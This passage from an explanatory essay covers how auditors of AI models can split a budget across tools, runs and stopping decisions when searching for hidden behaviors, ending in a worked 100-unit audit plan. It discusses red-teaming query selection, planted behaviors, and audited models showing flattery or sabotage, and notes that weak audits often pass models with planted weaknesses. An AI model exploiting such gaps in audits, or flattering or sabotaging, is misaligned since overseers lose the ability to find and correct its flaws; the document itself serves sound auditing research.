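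The loss in that example is small, and Good-UCB still beat an even split in a simulation that broke the assumption. *Multivariate Species Sampling Models* (2025) instead models the overlap directly by treating populations as dependent, so what a searcher finds in one changes the expectations for the others.

Good-UCB also assumes that every draw uses the same amount of the budget and that every result can be recognized immediately, but neither is true of an audit. Dividing each score by the budget used for a run and its checks is a reasonable adjustment, but the proofs don't cover it.

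Good-UCB's most serious problem arises when the auditor is looking for a single hidden behavior. Until a run finds something, f₁ is zero for every tool, so the score depends only on how often the auditor has used each one. Good-UCB then always picks the least-used tool, so it splits the budget evenly. For this kind of search, the auditor should rely on success rates from planted behaviors and Blackwell's rule. Good-UCB is more useful for an audit that turns up many small flaws.

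### Dropping the worst half

Successive halving discards options instead of scoring them. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) credits it to Karnin and colleagues (2013). The searcher divides the budget equally among several rounds, tests the remaining options equally in each round, and drops the worst half after each one. With eight tools and 48 runs, there are three rounds of 16 runs. Each tool first gets two runs, then the best four get four more each, and then the best two get another eight each.

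Successive halving selects one tool, but an audit may need several that find different things. Its early cuts are also unreliable when success is rare. For example, a tool that succeeds in 35% of runs has a 42% chance of failing both of its first two. The method is therefore better suited to a pilot in which the auditor compares many versions of one tool and can count partial progress as well as complete successes.

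### What adaptive red teaming has gained

Exploration has to leave enough budget to act on what it reveals. *RedTWIZ* (2025) describes a red-teaming competition in which teams could probe each target for weaknesses before a tournament that counted toward the score. *Red-Bandit* (2025) reports that choosing attack styles with a bandit rule beat a competing method when there were enough queries to explore the styles first. Adapting choices to the remaining budget may also help. In *PrimeScientist* (2026), an automated research system that chose which plan to develop this way earned an average reward of 0.598, compared with 0.563 for always favoring the plan that looked best and 0.546 for choosing at random.

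Past results can reduce the need for exploration, as long as they still apply. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) tested ways to order 30 attacks with only five attempts allowed per request. Ranking the attacks by their earlier success rates was a strong starting point. When a new defense made that ranking out of date, feedback from the current target became much more valuable. An auditor should start with rates from planted models and revise them during the audit.

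Jones and colleagues tested whether their forecasts of rare behavior could help a red-teamer decide how to use a compute budget. The red-teamer wants to find the query most likely to make a model give a specific harmful answer, and must choose either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.5 Haiku to write all the queries. The researchers took between 100 and 1,000 queries from each, then forecast which would produce the more dangerous query for the same compute. The budget was equivalent to between 10,000 and 90,000 Haiku queries, and each Sonnet query used 10 to 100 times as much of it as a Haiku query.

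Across 223 settings, the forecast picked the right model 63% of the time. Always picking the model that was more often the right choice would have scored 54%. When one model's best queries were more than 100 times as likely to succeed as the other's, the forecast was right 79% of the time. In one case, Sonnet's queries were better and improved faster with scale, but the forecast correctly favored Haiku because Haiku could write ten times as many.

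The real gain is smaller because the budget doesn't include the initial queries. If a Sonnet query uses ten times as much compute as a Haiku query, 1,000 queries from each use as much as 11,000 Haiku queries, more than half of a budget of 20,000. The test also required a known harmful answer whose probability the researchers could calculate. An auditor looking for an unknown behavior usually sees only whether a run succeeded, which is much less informative.

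### When another run is worth its cost

Another run is worthwhile if its expected value exceeds its cost, but an auditor of a new model doesn't know the chance of a find. Ferguson (1994), in *A Poisson Fishing Model*, describes how Rasmussen and Starr dealt with this problem in the search for new species. They replaced the unknown chance of a new species with the Good-Turing estimate, and the resulting rule did nearly as well as one that used the true chance. The searcher stops when

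f₁/n < c/R

where c is the cost of one observation and R the value of a new species. Gotelli, Chao and colleagues applied the rule to the ivory-billed woodpecker, which may be extinct, as *When Should You Stop Looking for a Possibly-Extinct Species?* recounts. Finding one would be so valuable that c/R is almost zero, so the search should continue until hardly any species in the survey have been seen just once.

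The time since the last find is a poor substitute for this estimate because it depends heavily on luck. Böhme's software test found a new path just seconds before the 24-hour mark, but that alone doesn't show how soon it would find the next one.

Finding a flaw can also change how many more the auditor should expect. Ferguson compares three cases. If the number of fish in a lake is known, each catch leaves one fewer. If the number follows a Poisson distribution with a known mean, the catch so far doesn't change how many fish we should expect to remain. If the mean itself is uncertain, a large catch suggests that many remain. An audit probably resembles the last case, because careless training can produce many flaws at once. Suppose an auditor expects two flaws on average, with uncertainty of a form that Ferguson's formula covers, and has searched long enough to find each flaw with probability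 one half. The auditor should expect 0.5 more flaws after finding none, but three more after finding five.

Comparing only the next run's expected value with the budget it uses can end an audit too soon. According to *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter, this comparison is always right when it favors continuing. When it favors stopping, it is reliable if no later result could reverse it. A new tool that needs setup can break that condition. Suppose setup takes 5 units of budget, and each run then uses 1 unit and finds flaws worth 3 units on average. Including setup, one run loses 3 units on average, but ten runs gain 15.

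An auditor who checks results along the way and can stop at any time may stop when chance has made the evidence look strong. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, solve this by treating the audit as a series of bets. Suppose a system is supposed to be right at least 90% of the time on every sizable group of cases, and the auditor bets that it is right only 70% of the time on some group. The auditor starts with a stake of 1, triples it after each wrong answer and multiplies it by 0.78 after each right one. Four wrong answers out of nine raise the stake to about 23. If the system meets the standard, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however the auditor chooses the cases and decides when to stop.

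Zhou and colleagues also prove that no valid test of this kind can usefully give a pass before the auditor has used the planned number of observations. An audit can end early if it confirms a flaw, but ending early without confirming one doesn't count as a pass. Even a completed audit may mean little, since weak sampling plans in their simulations often passed systems with a planted weakness. Their experiments covered weaknesses affecting at least 5% of cases, and behaviors much rarer than that would need far more observations.

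### Change the method before stopping

When finds dry up, the auditor should try another kind of run before stopping. The earlier example of an empty audit shows why.

In that example, the prior probability of a hidden behavior was 20%. The first kind of run could detect 60% of possible behaviors, each with p = 13%. Suppose a second kind could detect half of the rest, also with p = 13%, each run uses 1 unit, and finding the behavior is worth 300 units. Initially, a run of the first kind is three times as likely to succeed as one of the second. After eight runs of the first kind find nothing, the second kind is slightly more likely to succeed. After 12, another run of the first kind has an expected value of 0.98 units, less than the 1 unit it uses, while a run of the second kind has an expected value of 1.73 units.

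An auditor who considered only the first kind of run would stop there, but one who switches should make up to five runs of the second kind before stopping. The auditor stops then because further runs of either kind aren't worth the budget they would use, even though the probability of a hidden behavior is still about 9%.

Ferguson describes the same choice for a foraging animal, which has to decide when to leave a patch where food is running out. The best time to leave depends on how rich other patches are and how long it takes to reach them. For an auditor, the work of setting up a new tool, writing new prompts or bringing in another auditor model is like the travel time.

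### A plan for 100 units

The following plan combines these steps, using illustrative numbers. A short run uses 1 unit and a long run uses 2, including start-up. Each check of a suspicion uses half a unit. The auditor sets aside 30 units for a pilot, 50 for searching the new model and 20 for checking suspicions.

In the pilot, the auditor makes one long run with each of three tools on each of five models with known planted behaviors, for a total of 15 runs, or 30 units. A judge who knows the planted behaviors records whether each agent identified the behavior in the first half of the run, in the second half or not at all.

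| Tool | Identified within 1 unit | Identified within 2 units |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Text completion | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Activation reader | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| All tools | 2 of 15 | 7 of 15 |

The auditor should choose pilot models that still behave normally apart from the planted flaw. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows that planting a behavior can damage a model's other abilities. In a set of 19 planted models, a tool that translates internal activations into words worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge.

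**Choice of depth.** Only 2 of the 15 runs (13%) succeeded in their first half, but 5 of the remaining 13 (38%) succeeded in their second half. Continuing a run therefore looks better than restarting it, so the auditor chooses long runs. Fifteen runs give only a rough estimate, but stopping too late usually does less harm than stopping too soon. An auditor without the budget for a pilot could mix run lengths using the universal restart sequence.

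Together, the three tools identified four of the five planted behaviors. Their failure to identify the fifth is an early warning that the audit may need another method.

**A varied first round.** The auditor makes four long runs with each tool on the new model. Each of the 12 runs has a different prompt, and together they use 24 units. The top two suspicions from each run make 24, but merging duplicates leaves 18 to check, which takes 9 units. Three of the four chat runs find flattery, and the other finds nothing. The four text completion runs each find a different flaw, one of which is flattery. The activation reader finds nothing.

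Every tool has had four runs, so the Good-UCB margins are equal and the tools' ranking depends only on how many flaws each has seen exactly once. Text completion has three and the other tools have none. The auditor spends 12 units on six more runs, four with text completion and one with each of the other two tools in case their first results were unlucky. Two of the text completion runs repeat earlier flaws, one finds a new flaw and one finds nothing. Chat finds flattery again, and the activation reader finds nothing. Checking six new suspicions uses 3 units.

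**Stopping rule.** Before the audit, the auditor decided that a new flaw would be worth 20 units. A long run with two checks uses up to 3 units, so it is worth making only if the chance of finding a new flaw is at least 15%. Eight text-completion runs have turned up two flaws exactly once each, which puts the estimated chance of a new flaw at two in eight, or 25%, so the auditor makes another run. It repeats one of those two flaws, leaving only one flaw seen once in nine runs, and the estimate falls to 11%, below the 15% needed. The estimates for the other tools are zero, although five runs each are weak evidence.

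The auditor now changes the method, using a different auditor model and prompts from someone who hasn't seen the earlier ones. The auditor guesses that the first such run has a 25% chance of finding a new flaw, and weights this guess as if one of four earlier runs had succeeded. Three runs find no new flaw. The estimate falls to 20%, then 17%, then 14%, and the auditor stops searching. These runs use 6 units, and checking their six suspicions uses 3.

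The audit has used 89 units. The 11 units left in the reserve cover second checks on 22 of the 25 suspicions that the auditor rejected. The table shows the final division of the budget.

| Use | Units |
|---|---|
| Pilot on planted models | 30 |
| First round, 12 runs | 24 |
| Second round, 6 runs | 12 |
| One more text completion run | 2 |
| Three runs with a new method | 6 |
| First checks of 30 suspicions | 15 |
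| Second checks of 22 rejected suspicions | 11 |
| Total | 100 |

The stopping point depends heavily on the value of a find. If the auditor were looking for sabotage and valued finding it at 300 units, a run would need only a 1% chance of success to be worthwhile. The auditor would then use the whole search budget, devoting the last runs to untried methods.
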